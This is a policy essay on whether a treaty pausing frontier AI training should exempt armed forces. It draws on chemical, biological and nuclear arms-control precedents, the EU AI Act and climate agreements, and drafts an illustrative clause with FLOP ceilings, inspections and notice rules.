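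Sabotage also requires knowing what the rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state with poor intelligence may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race towards superintelligence dangerous, with or without their strategy, and that the inspections they recommend would improve visibility. The reply is fair, but those inspections require much of the cooperation that was assumed to be unattainable.

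The threat might also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile threats will remain, and the situation will become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives examples of sabotage that include operations against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. None of these countries was a nuclear superpower when it was targeted, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

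Other disputes concern speed. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a short lead into a long one. Abecassis fears that this could happen within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years under most projections, and that states could set earlier red lines if those projections proved wrong.

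Wang sounded more worried in November 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

### When the rival has the same discretion

Neither side would sign a treaty that let only the other's military train frontier AI, so a government that wants discretion must accept that its rival will have it too. Dodge and Hochberg avoid this difficulty because they do not want equal rules. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny China the means to follow. Their position is coherent, but it is a case against a moratorium and gives China no reason to join one. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who already regard both sides of the American debate as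 attempts to contain their country.

Letting every state decide for itself on military training helps a state whose rival would have cheated on a ban, because it can keep up without breaking the treaty, but hurts one whose rival would have obeyed, because that rival may now train too. Suppose a government expects both militaries to train frontier models if the treaty lets them, and thinks falling behind a secret cheat would be three times as bad as an open race. It should prefer leaving the decision to each state only if it puts the chance of successful cheating under a ban above one in three. Better verification lowers that chance, and fear that a race would end in loss of control over AI raises the threshold.

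A self-judging clause would benefit some countries more than others, even though it gave them all the same rights. A country with more chips and researchers could make more use of the exception, and one with no frontier programme would gain almost nothing from it. The clause would suit whichever government expected to win an unrestricted military race, and that government's rivals would have good reason to ask for limits on the exception before they signed.

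## The case for a declared and limited military exception

Those rivals could ask for an exception that lets armed forces train above the limit, but only within bounds that all parties have agreed to and can check. The case for this middle position rests on the prediction that governments will find a way to train military models whatever they sign. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could agree to exempt themselves, or use a veto to protect a training run. Under Miotti's, either could leave on six months' notice. A written exception can include a ceiling and inspectors, which these improvised exceptions lack.

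A written ceiling also helps insiders recognise cheating. An engineer who knows that the navy is limited to 10^26 FLOP a year, and who sees it use twice that, has a violation to report.

However, a lawful military programme will obtain chips and recruit researchers more easily than an illegal one, and a single exempt run might produce the misaligned superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear. A ceiling on exempt runs would prevent that only if it were below the size at which a run becomes dangerous, and nobody knows what that size is. A limited exception is therefore a gamble that a complete ban would be widely evaded and that runs somewhat above the ordinary limit are survivable.

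Neither draft treaty has a clause of this kind, so the wording below is illustrative. Much of it is adapted from treaties on chemicals, germs and nuclear material, whose drafters also had to decide what armed forces could still do with those materials.

### What counts as protection

A drafter might begin by restricting the purpose of exempt training runs: "A Party may conduct a training run above the limit only to protect its armed forces or population against attacks that use AI." This would rule out a targeting system, an assistant for headquarters staff and any model for sale. It would do little to restrict a model that searches software for flaws, because a navy can use such a model to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's, and the training run may look the same either way.

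The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, under which the OPCW carries out inspections, deals with a similar problem partly by measuring quantities. Parties may never make or keep chemical weapons, but an army that wants to test gas masks needs some nerve agent. The treaty therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals". A laboratory can test masks with very little agent, while an army preparing for chemical war needs many tonnes, so an inspector who measures the stock learns something about the owner's intention.

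Under a similar test in the Biological Weapons Convention, parties may keep germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" in quantities that those purposes justify, but the convention has no numerical cap and no inspectors. A cap would be less useful for germs, because a few vials are enough to grow a large batch.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to settle accusations of cheating. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) records American allegations against Russia and North Korea, Russian allegations against the United States, and Boris Yeltsin's admission that his own country had broken the convention. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that governments discussed a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against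 it for fear of losing trade secrets. AI companies with defence contracts would have the same motive to oppose verification.

A trained model is more like a germ than a chemical, because one copy is enough for defence or attack and its owner can make more with almost no effort. The size of a training run is therefore weak evidence of what the model is for, and a moratorium with only a purpose test would be about as enforceable as the Biological Weapons Convention. The test still has some use, because an official has to sign a statement of purpose that a defector or a leaked document may later prove false.

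### A ceiling and a single site

Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) adds hard limits for the most dangerous agents, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lists in its Schedule 1. Most of these limits have a plausible counterpart for AI training.

| Rule for Schedule 1 chemicals | Possible rule for exempt training |
|---|---|
| A state may hold at most 1 tonne at any time | None, because copies of a model cost almost nothing |
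| A state may acquire at most 1 tonne a year | At most 10^26 FLOP in any 12 months |
| One small-scale production facility, with narrow exceptions | One declared data centre |
| Reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each, and 500 litres in total for those above 5 litres | At most 8,000 H100-equivalents |
| Description of a new facility 180 days before it opens, then yearly forecasts and reports | The same |
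| On-site inspections and monitoring instruments | Inspectors count chips and operations |

A defence exception to the single-facility rule lets a state make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site, which it must also declare and open to inspection. Under the annex, laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything, but this exemption does not cover protective work. The rules are thus stricter for defence than for medicine, which is the reverse of what most advocates of a military exception want.

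The limit on vessels slows down cheating. A plant with small vessels that may not be set up for continuous production would take a long time to make much more than a tonne, and inspectors would visit in the meantime. A limit on chips could do the same. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 8,000 H100 chips perform about 10^26 operations in a year, so a ministry that wanted to go far beyond its allowance would have to bring in more hardware. But a chip limit would restrict computation only approximately. The same chips might do twice as much with 8-bit arithmetic, so inspectors would still have to measure what they had done.

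The ceiling might read: "A Party's exempt runs may not exceed 10^26 FLOP in total in any 12 months, including failed runs and further training of the same model." A ministry could split one large run into several small ones without the last phrase, and without the rolling period it could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January on a single model.

A drafter could instead limit the number of runs, for example to one a year. Belfield observes that companies train frontier models only once or twice a year, and that each run takes months and a large part of the company's computing power, so outsiders could count the runs fairly easily. But a ministry with only one run would make it as large as possible. It could also pause the run, change the data, resume and call it all one run.

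A fixed FLOP ceiling will also eventually allow the kind of model it was supposed to prevent, because training methods improve. Training efficiency has historically tripled each year, so to keep the permitted models from becoming more capable at that rate, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year. It would then reach the moratorium's ordinary limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years, unless they had lowered that limit too. A defence ministry may well refuse an allowance that nearly disappears within one government's term.

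The chemical ceiling is also too low to allow a serious stockpile. Each state may hold one tonne, whereas Cold War arsenals held tens of thousands. Nobody can name a FLOP total for AI training that is similarly harmless, and a state needs only one successful model.

To confine exempt runs to one site, the agreement would need a sentence such as: "A Party shall conduct every exempt run at a single facility, whose location and number of chips it has declared." This would stop a company from doing a military run in its commercial data centre and give inspectors one building to watch. But it would also tell rivals where the site is, and under the strategy of threatened sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, that site would be the first target. Inspecting the declared site also wouldn't reveal a second one, and a hidden copy of an 8,000-chip facility would be slightly smaller than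 the sites that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find.

### Notice without classified knowledge

An army that accepts a ceiling may still refuse to explain what it is training. Notice could be limited to a few facts: "A Party shall give 120 days' notice of the location, dates and maximum FLOP of an exempt run. It need not disclose classified knowledge of the data or the military use." This prevents surprise and takes the ministry little time, since, as Belfield notes, a frontier run already involves long planning. But four months is long enough for a rival to hack the facility or prepare a run of its own. A government could also give notice of runs it never meant to conduct, to make rivals waste effort on them.

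The model for such wording is the nuclear rule on submarine fuel. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays out of weapons. A submarine reactor is military but not a weapon, and inspectors cannot follow it on patrol. VCDNP (2023), a study from a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains that the treaty did not ban military uses other than weapons, so a committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors negotiated a procedure for them.

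Paragraph 14 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the model agreement also known as INFCIRC/153, sets out that procedure. The state informs the agency of the activity and makes clear that it will not use the material in weapons or break an earlier promise of peaceful use. The state and the agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency agrees to the timing, procedure and reporting, but its agreement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

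For a moratorium, this is a better precedent for secrecy than for permission to train. Paragraph 14 suspends inspection but leaves the ban on weapons in force, whereas a training exception would permit what the moratorium bans. A closer equivalent would let a navy take some chips out of inspection if it promised not to train above the limit. That would be riskier than the nuclear version because an inspector can measure returned reactor fuel and look for a shortfall, but an ordinary chip looks the same whether or not it has trained a forbidden model. Paragraph 14 is worth copying for its requirement that the state report the quantity of material, while letting it keep the purpose secret.

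Nobody knows how well the paragraph works, because no country has yet concluded an arrangement under it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* (November 2026). Australia and Brazil are both in talks with the agency, which publishes a yearly report on each. South Korea became the third case when it formally asked for consultations in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that technical talks will continue throughout 2027.

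Australia's case is the most bitterly disputed. Britain and the United States are helping it acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 pact. A 2025 IAEA circular relays panellists' objections that the plan would move large amounts of weapon-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a state without nuclear weapons. The panellists also question how the parties interpret the rule. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the three AUKUS governments reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that Australia will accept robust checks.

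South Korea plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, compared with more than 90% for typical weapons, but it has run into a similar dispute over procedure. China argued in November 2026 that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate. The AUKUS governments also defend confidential talks, and say the finished Australian arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action", which does not settle whether the Board must approve it or only take note of it. The drafters of 1972 left this question open, and governments are now arguing about it over particular submarines. A training exception should specify which body decides, and what it may decide, before anyone has a particular training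 run to defend.

### Consent from rivals

The parties could go further and require permission: "An exempt run may begin only if no member of the Council objects within 60 days of notice." This rule would stop every run that a rival found threatening, and most others too, since a government loses nothing by objecting. The most likely way around a deadlock is for two powers to approve each other's runs, which would leave states without a seat on the Council facing two military programmes instead of none.

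Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state approves its own production facility without needing a rival's consent. A fixed ceiling and regular inspections serve as the safeguard instead. A moratorium could similarly let a rival's objection delay a training run but not block it, which would give the two sides time to negotiate.

Suppliers can exercise an informal veto by withholding supplies. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the IAEA arrangement is in effect a precondition for obtaining fuel, because Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks went badly. A country that exports AI chips could likewise refuse to supply an exempt facility until its owner agrees to inspections. This would work on countries that import chips, but much less well on a power that can make its own.

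### Keeping exempt models out of civilian use

If a defence contractor could sell models it had trained for the army, companies would use the exception to get round the moratorium. A clause to prevent this might read: "A Party may not transfer an exempt model, or any model trained on its outputs, to anyone outside its armed forces and intelligence services." The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex has similar rules. A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party and only for permitted purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW's secretariat 30 days before the transfer.

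Chemicals are easier to confine than models, though. A contractor can copy a model onto a drive, and an engineer who leaves the military programme for a bank takes knowledge of the training methods with them. The phrase "trained on its outputs" covers a cheaper route: a company asks the military model millions of questions and uses the answers to train a commercial one. An inspector would find this very hard to prove.

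Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a way to make such leaks more visible, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND. They expect efforts to control AI itself to fail, because military and civilian systems look so alike that any useful check would expose secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems recognisable. Members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military model, run it on separate hardware and isolated networks, and submit to audits. Allies would have to adopt the same standards to receive military AI, and companies might join to keep access to government contracts.

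Vaynman and Volpe find the history of rockets encouraging. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled launchers above ground to carry heavier payloads, so observers could easily tell the two apart. But the superpowers separated them to get better missiles and better launchers, not for the sake of arms control. Armed forces currently have the opposite incentive with AI, because they mostly use commercial models, and separate military ones would cost more and might perform worse.

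The cartel would govern the use of AI in weapons, not training, so it could only supplement an exception. A watermark, if nobody had removed it, would help an inspector identify a military model running in a bank, but not a commercial model that had learned from the military one. Vaynman and Volpe also concede that their scheme works only if cheating brings a short and limited advantage. They write that if the first state to reach human-level AI could eliminate its rivals' defences, the temptation to cheat would be too great for any agreement.

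### Suspension for everyone

A treaty could suspend every party's right to train when one party abuses it: "If a Party exceeds its ceiling or refuses inspection, no Party may begin an exempt run until the others vote to restore the right." A government considering a violation would know that it would also halt its own lawful programme. The suspension would be automatic, so the other parties would not have to debate whether to punish a powerful state. The interwar naval treaties took the opposite approach, with an escalator clause that let the other powers build more once any state had exceeded the limits.

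Shared suspension can backfire, however. A country that values its own exempt programme has a reason to ignore a rival's violation, since reporting it would shut down both programmes. Worse, a state that has just finished the model it wanted could break the rules on purpose to stop everyone else from training theirs. It would be better to shut down the violator's facility first, and suspend the other parties' programmes only if the violator refused to comply or the other parties could not establish what it had trained.

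The condition that triggers a penalty matters as much as the penalty itself. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement lets the Board act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that material has stayed out of weapons, even without proof that the state made a bomb. A training exception could use the same standard, so that a ministry that kept inspectors from measuring its chips would lose its allowance even without proof of what the chips had computed. The model agreement also keeps such findings out of arbitration, though states may not accept that for AI. Whether a court could overrule the findings is a separate difficulty.

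### Withdrawal, the exception nobody has to write

If a moratorium has no military exception, a government that wants to train frontier AI can still leave. Finke describes how states have left other treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still refuse to recognise its withdrawal.

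Even without a withdrawal clause, a state could still leave the treaty in some circumstances. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if all the other parties consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state may also invoke an unforeseen change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke suggests that one such change might be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the agreement's members.

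Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, a period he bases on the same danger. He imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Finke adds that four months is short for a treaty. In one study of 86 agreements, only 28% had notice periods of four months or less. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

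His calculation protects members against an outsider but does little to protect them from one another. A member that already has a large cluster can start a training run the day it leaves. Its rivals would want as much notice as possible, so they would be much better served by Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large clusters before departure.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter still. It also requires 12 months' notice, and a state in an armed conflict cannot leave until the conflict is over. A moratorium with this rule would prevent a state from withdrawing when its armed forces most wanted it to. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, which suggests that military leaders would oppose such a rule.

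Withdrawal is also excessive for a government that wants only one military model, because the government has to leave the whole agreement and its rivals are then free to train competing models. A limited exception would let the government stay in the agreement, provided that using the exception were less trouble than leaving.

### One composite clause, and a run to test it

The following article combines the limits and, where rivals disagree, chooses delay over a veto.

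1. A Party may conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP to protect its armed forces or population against attacks that use AI.
2. Its exempt runs may not exceed 10^26 FLOP in total in any 12 months, including failed runs and further training. This ceiling falls by two-thirds on each anniversary of the treaty.
3. It shall conduct these runs at one facility with no more than 8,000 H100-equivalents, which it shall declare 180 days before first use. Inspectors may count the chips and their operations, but may not demand classified knowledge of the data or the military use.
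4. It shall give all Parties 120 days' notice of the dates and maximum FLOP of each run. An objection by any Party delays the run by 60 days.
5. It may not transfer an exempt model, or a model trained on its outputs, outside its armed forces and intelligence services.
6. If inspectors cannot verify compliance with paragraphs 2 and 3, the Party shall switch off the facility within 7 days. If it does not, no Party may begin an exempt run until the others vote to restore the right.

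Country A's navy wants a model that detects AI-directed break-ins on its ships' networks. The training data include secret records of past attacks, so the run is classified. It needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 50 times the ordinary limit, half the yearly ceiling, and 2.5 times Belfield's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.

A declares its facility on the day the treaty takes effect and gives notice of the run 60 days later. A could start the run on day 180. Its 8,000 chips, working at 40% of their theoretical speed, would need about 183 days, so the navy would have its model on day 363, two days before the ceiling falls.

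Country B objects, and the start moves to day 240. By the first anniversary, A has used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling has just dropped to 3.3 × 10^25, so the run is now illegal with a third of the work still to do. The drafters meant B's objection to delay the run, but the falling ceiling makes it a veto. They can fix this by applying the ceiling in force on the day of notice, which would let A finish on day 423. A would also be wise to declare more compute than it expects to need, since a crash that forced it to restart after 60 days would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to the total.

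The inspectors confirm the 8,000 chips and the number of operations. They cannot tell B whether the model will also break into B's ships, and neither can anyone else outside A's navy. A smaller problem arises when the chips stay on after the run ends, because the inspectors cannot tell whether A is using the finished model or training it further. The simplest answer is to count every operation at the site as training, but that would push A to run the finished model at another site. The transfer ban allows this as long as the model stays with the armed forces, but inspectors at the original site would not see any further training done at the new one.

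A might also compare this with withdrawing from the moratorium. After Finke's four-month notice period, it could use a commercial cluster of 100,000 chips to finish the same run in 15 days. It would have the model on about day 135, with no limit on the next one. Without a much harsher withdrawal clause, like Scher and colleagues' 12 months' notice and surrendered clusters, a government in a hurry would have little reason to use the composite clause.

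## Would states insist? What existing rules do about military activity

A government that expected its armed forces to need frontier models would probably ask for an exception before signing rather than count on withdrawing later. Existing rules give some idea of how often governments ask for such exceptions and what they get. Laws and treaties on AI and greenhouse gases mostly leave out armed forces. Weapons treaties bind them directly, though the United States has used inspection rules and domestic legislation to regain some freedom of action.

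### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets duties for people who sell or use AI in the EU. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies no matter who carries out the activity, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries.

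In practice, the word "exclusively" restricts companies that sell AI systems more than the armed forces that use them. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a company that offers one facial-recognition system to both the police and an intelligence agency has to make it comply with the Act. If an army lends its own system to the police, even temporarily, the Act covers that use too. But when someone uses a system sold for civilian purposes for military ones, that use falls outside the Act, according to the part of the preamble reproduced by DATUREX.

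The exclusion is harder to apply to frontier models because it names only "AI systems". The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. INNOQ's *Article 2* lists these providers among those the Act covers, and the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that sells such a model to banks keeps its duties when an army buys the same model. It is less clear whether a company has these duties if it trains a large model only for a defence ministry. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover that model, because a model is not yet a system. The company could reply that the opening words of Article 2(3) protect national security powers regardless of who carries out the work. A ministry that trained its own model and supplied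 it to no one might not have these duties, because they apply to models that a provider places on the market.

Member states asked for much of this exclusion. The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). In November 2022 the Council, which represents member governments, adopted a position that also exempted defence and national security because several governments wanted it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (2025), Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann obtained minutes of a meeting that month at which France's representative said the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Eight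 other governments later backed France. The dispute was mainly about surveillance of public spaces, and none of the reported exchanges concerned a right to train large models.

*Recital 24* in the preamble, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives more formal reasons. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and public international law already governs defence. A moratorium would itself be public international law, so the second reason does not support exempting armies from it.

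The governments were also reacting to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, so EU law still applied when a state enlisted private companies (Vogiatzoglou, 2024, *The AI Act National Security Exception*). In 2021 the member states put a broader exception into their draft of a privacy regulation, and almost the same wording later went into the AI Act. Since they went to this trouble over surveillance, they would probably insist on an exception for frontier training too.

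Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies will make much use of the AI Act's exception, which spares a product some testing and paperwork, because building a separate version for security agencies alone may not pay. Companies would have a stronger incentive to use an exception to a moratorium, because exempt models would be the only new frontier models that anyone could lawfully train.

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

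The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect the state's democratic institutions. A government may therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Its army is excluded entirely, because matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

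The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes defence because the Council's founding statute keeps defence out of the organisation's work, according to the Council's explanatory report (2024). No government needed to argue for that exclusion. The same reason does not apply to national security, which the Council's own European Convention on Human Rights covers. Vogiatzoglou attributes the national-security exclusion to the same political will that shaped the AI Act. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* names the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom as states that wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, which is a separate request from the security exclusion. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly proposed limiting what states could do in the name of security, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, but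 the exclusion survived. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects it to reduce the treaty's effect.

Neither the convention nor the AI Act restricts training as a moratorium would. The convention leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the European Commission, the AI Act does not apply to research and development before a model's release. Both allow commercial developers to train models of any size, so armed forces had no training limit to be exempted from. The two texts are good evidence that governments shield their security services from outside rules almost by habit, but weaker evidence of what a government would do if a treaty restrained a rival in return.

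The United Nations also separates civilian from military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, on the terms of a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it. Both deal only with non-military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), published in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The paper names no government that asked for this exclusion. The panel writes reports and cannot restrict anyone, so the exclusion matters mainly because it limits what the panel will know. If a moratorium relied on such a panel to decide when to lower the FLOP limit, the panel's advice would miss whatever military laboratories had discovered.

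### Military emissions

The climate agreements are a closer comparison in one respect, because they limit fuel burning, which armies and companies both do. Before governments met in Kyoto in 1997, the Pentagon worried that emission limits would hamper operations abroad. The conference decided that emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter would not count towards any country's total. It also kept fuel for international shipping and aviation out of the totals. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation, told the Senate in 1998 that the delegation had secured everything the Defense Department considered necessary.

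The exemption was partial, since fuel that an army burned at home still counted. It also failed to bring the United States into the Kyoto Protocol. Before the conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The exemption resolved the military's objection but not the Senate's, which were decisive, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

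The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention armed forces. Each country sets its own target and can decide how to treat military emissions within it. Developed countries report their emissions every year, but the reporting rules let them merge categories to protect military secrets.

The Kyoto precedent makes a military exception look safer than it would be in a moratorium. Kyoto limited national emissions totals, so a government could spare its navy by cutting emissions from power stations instead, and the atmosphere would be no worse off. A moratorium limits individual training runs, and if a military run produced a dangerous model, closing a commercial data centre would not offset the danger.

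### Treaties that bind armed forces

Governments have also accepted rules that directly restrict their own forces. The biological and chemical weapons conventions allow protective work, and the chemical convention also permits military uses of chemicals that do not depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel. Neither convention lets a state keep the weapons, even if it believes its security requires them.

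Nuclear treaties restrict military activity just as directly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors checked the other's work. The START treaty of 1991 capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and New START later lowered the cap to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. It is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

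A general military exception would have left almost nothing of the INF Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only armed forces had intermediate-range missiles, so the INF Treaty would have applied to no missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have kept a little more purpose, since it also covers the chemical industry and helps keep nerve agents away from terrorists, but the exception would have exempted the stockpiles, which belonged to armies.

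A training moratorium is only partly comparable to the INF Treaty, because a moratorium that exempted armies would still restrict companies. The comparison is exact only for dangers that a single military training run could cause by itself.

Negotiators accommodated military needs in these treaties by narrowing the prohibitions. The INF Treaty did not apply to missiles built solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface. The test ban prohibits nuclear explosions but not computer simulations, which help nuclear-armed states maintain their arsenals without testing. A moratorium that let militaries keep running existing models would make a similar allowance.

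Existing treaties are a biased sample, however, because talks that collapsed over military objections produced no treaty to study. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, shows what can happen when a major power is refused an exception. The United States wanted to keep mines in South Korea, among other changes, and did not sign after the other governments refused. China and Russia stayed out too. The convention came to bind more than 160 states, though Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. The mine ban still saved lives without the largest powers, but a training moratorium would achieve little without them because hardly anyone else can train frontier models.

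### How exceptions return through inspection

A state can accept a ban and still keep inspectors out. The United States has reserved the power to do this for both nuclear and chemical inspections, though the legal basis differs.

An Additional Protocol gives the IAEA wider access to a country's nuclear sites and information than ordinary safeguards do. The American version, in force since 2009, does not apply where it would give the agency access to activities "with direct national security significance", and the US government decides which activities those are. Other states lost little by agreeing, because the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, had no duty to accept inspections. It offered them partly to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

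American officials apply this exclusion mostly when they decide what to declare, before an inspector arrives. Outsiders cannot count those decisions. There is no well-known case of the United States using the clause to turn inspectors away.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exclusion. It forbids reservations to its articles and allows a challenge inspection at any site in a member state, with managed access to protect unrelated secrets. The US Senate nevertheless made it a condition of ratification that no samples leave the country for analysis. Congress then passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security interests. This power exists only in American law, so a president who used it could break the treaty.

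No president appears to have used it, but there has been little occasion to, because no state requested a challenge inspection anywhere in the convention's first 25 years. The law may have discouraged requests to inspect the United States, though governments had other reasons to hold back, including the embarrassment of accusing another state and finding nothing.

Something similar could happen to a moratorium that bound armed forces on the same terms as companies. A legislature could approve the treaty and then authorise the head of government to close any military data centre to inspectors. Refusing inspectors access would protect an illegal training run almost as well as an exemption would. Drafters could require each state to show the others its implementing law before the treaty takes effect. They could also make denial of access enough to justify switching a facility off, as in the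 composite clause above.

### Regulation or arms control

Whether governments insist on an exception seems to depend on what kind of agreement they think they are negotiating. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, relies on the same power. Market rules are meant to give the public safe products. A government gains little when a neighbour's army follows them, so it gives up little by exempting armies. In arms control, however, each side accepts limits on its own forces to obtain limits on the other's, so it cannot exempt its own forces without losing the limits it wanted.

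Trade and technology ministries might well lead the talks on a moratorium, since most of its rules would apply to companies, chips and data centres. Their standard clause would exempt the military from the start, perhaps before anyone had worked out how much training the exemption could allow. If defence ministries led instead, their main concern would be how the treaty dealt with their rivals' military programmes.

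States could get much of the effect of a military exception through the way a moratorium defines its terms. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and still disagree about definitions. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons. Most states wanted to delete it because it might exclude weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, while others thought that requiring all three functions would narrow the talks too much. A moratorium would probably face a similar dispute over what counts as a training run. A defence ministry could accept the ban and then argue that fine-tuning a model,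 or letting it practise in a simulator, is not training.

Some governments may object to any training limit because it restricts AI technology itself. When the UN secretary-general collected views on military AI for a 2025 report, many states wanted rules on how armies use AI rather than on the technology. A government with that view could agree to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and still reject any ceiling on training military AI.

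Civilian and military AI are also becoming harder to separate. In October 2025 the European Commission named defence as one of 11 priority sectors in its strategy for spreading AI. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's usual practice of governing civilian and military AI separately. As armies buy more from commercial developers, a military exclusion could cover more of the industry.

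Governments that want a moratorium to bind armed forces should therefore negotiate this at the start, with defence officials taking part. They may find that no agreement is possible. But if they begin with a treaty that covers only commercial training and leave armed forces for later, each military will have time to build a programme it does not want to give up.

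## United States and Chinese positions on limits to military AI

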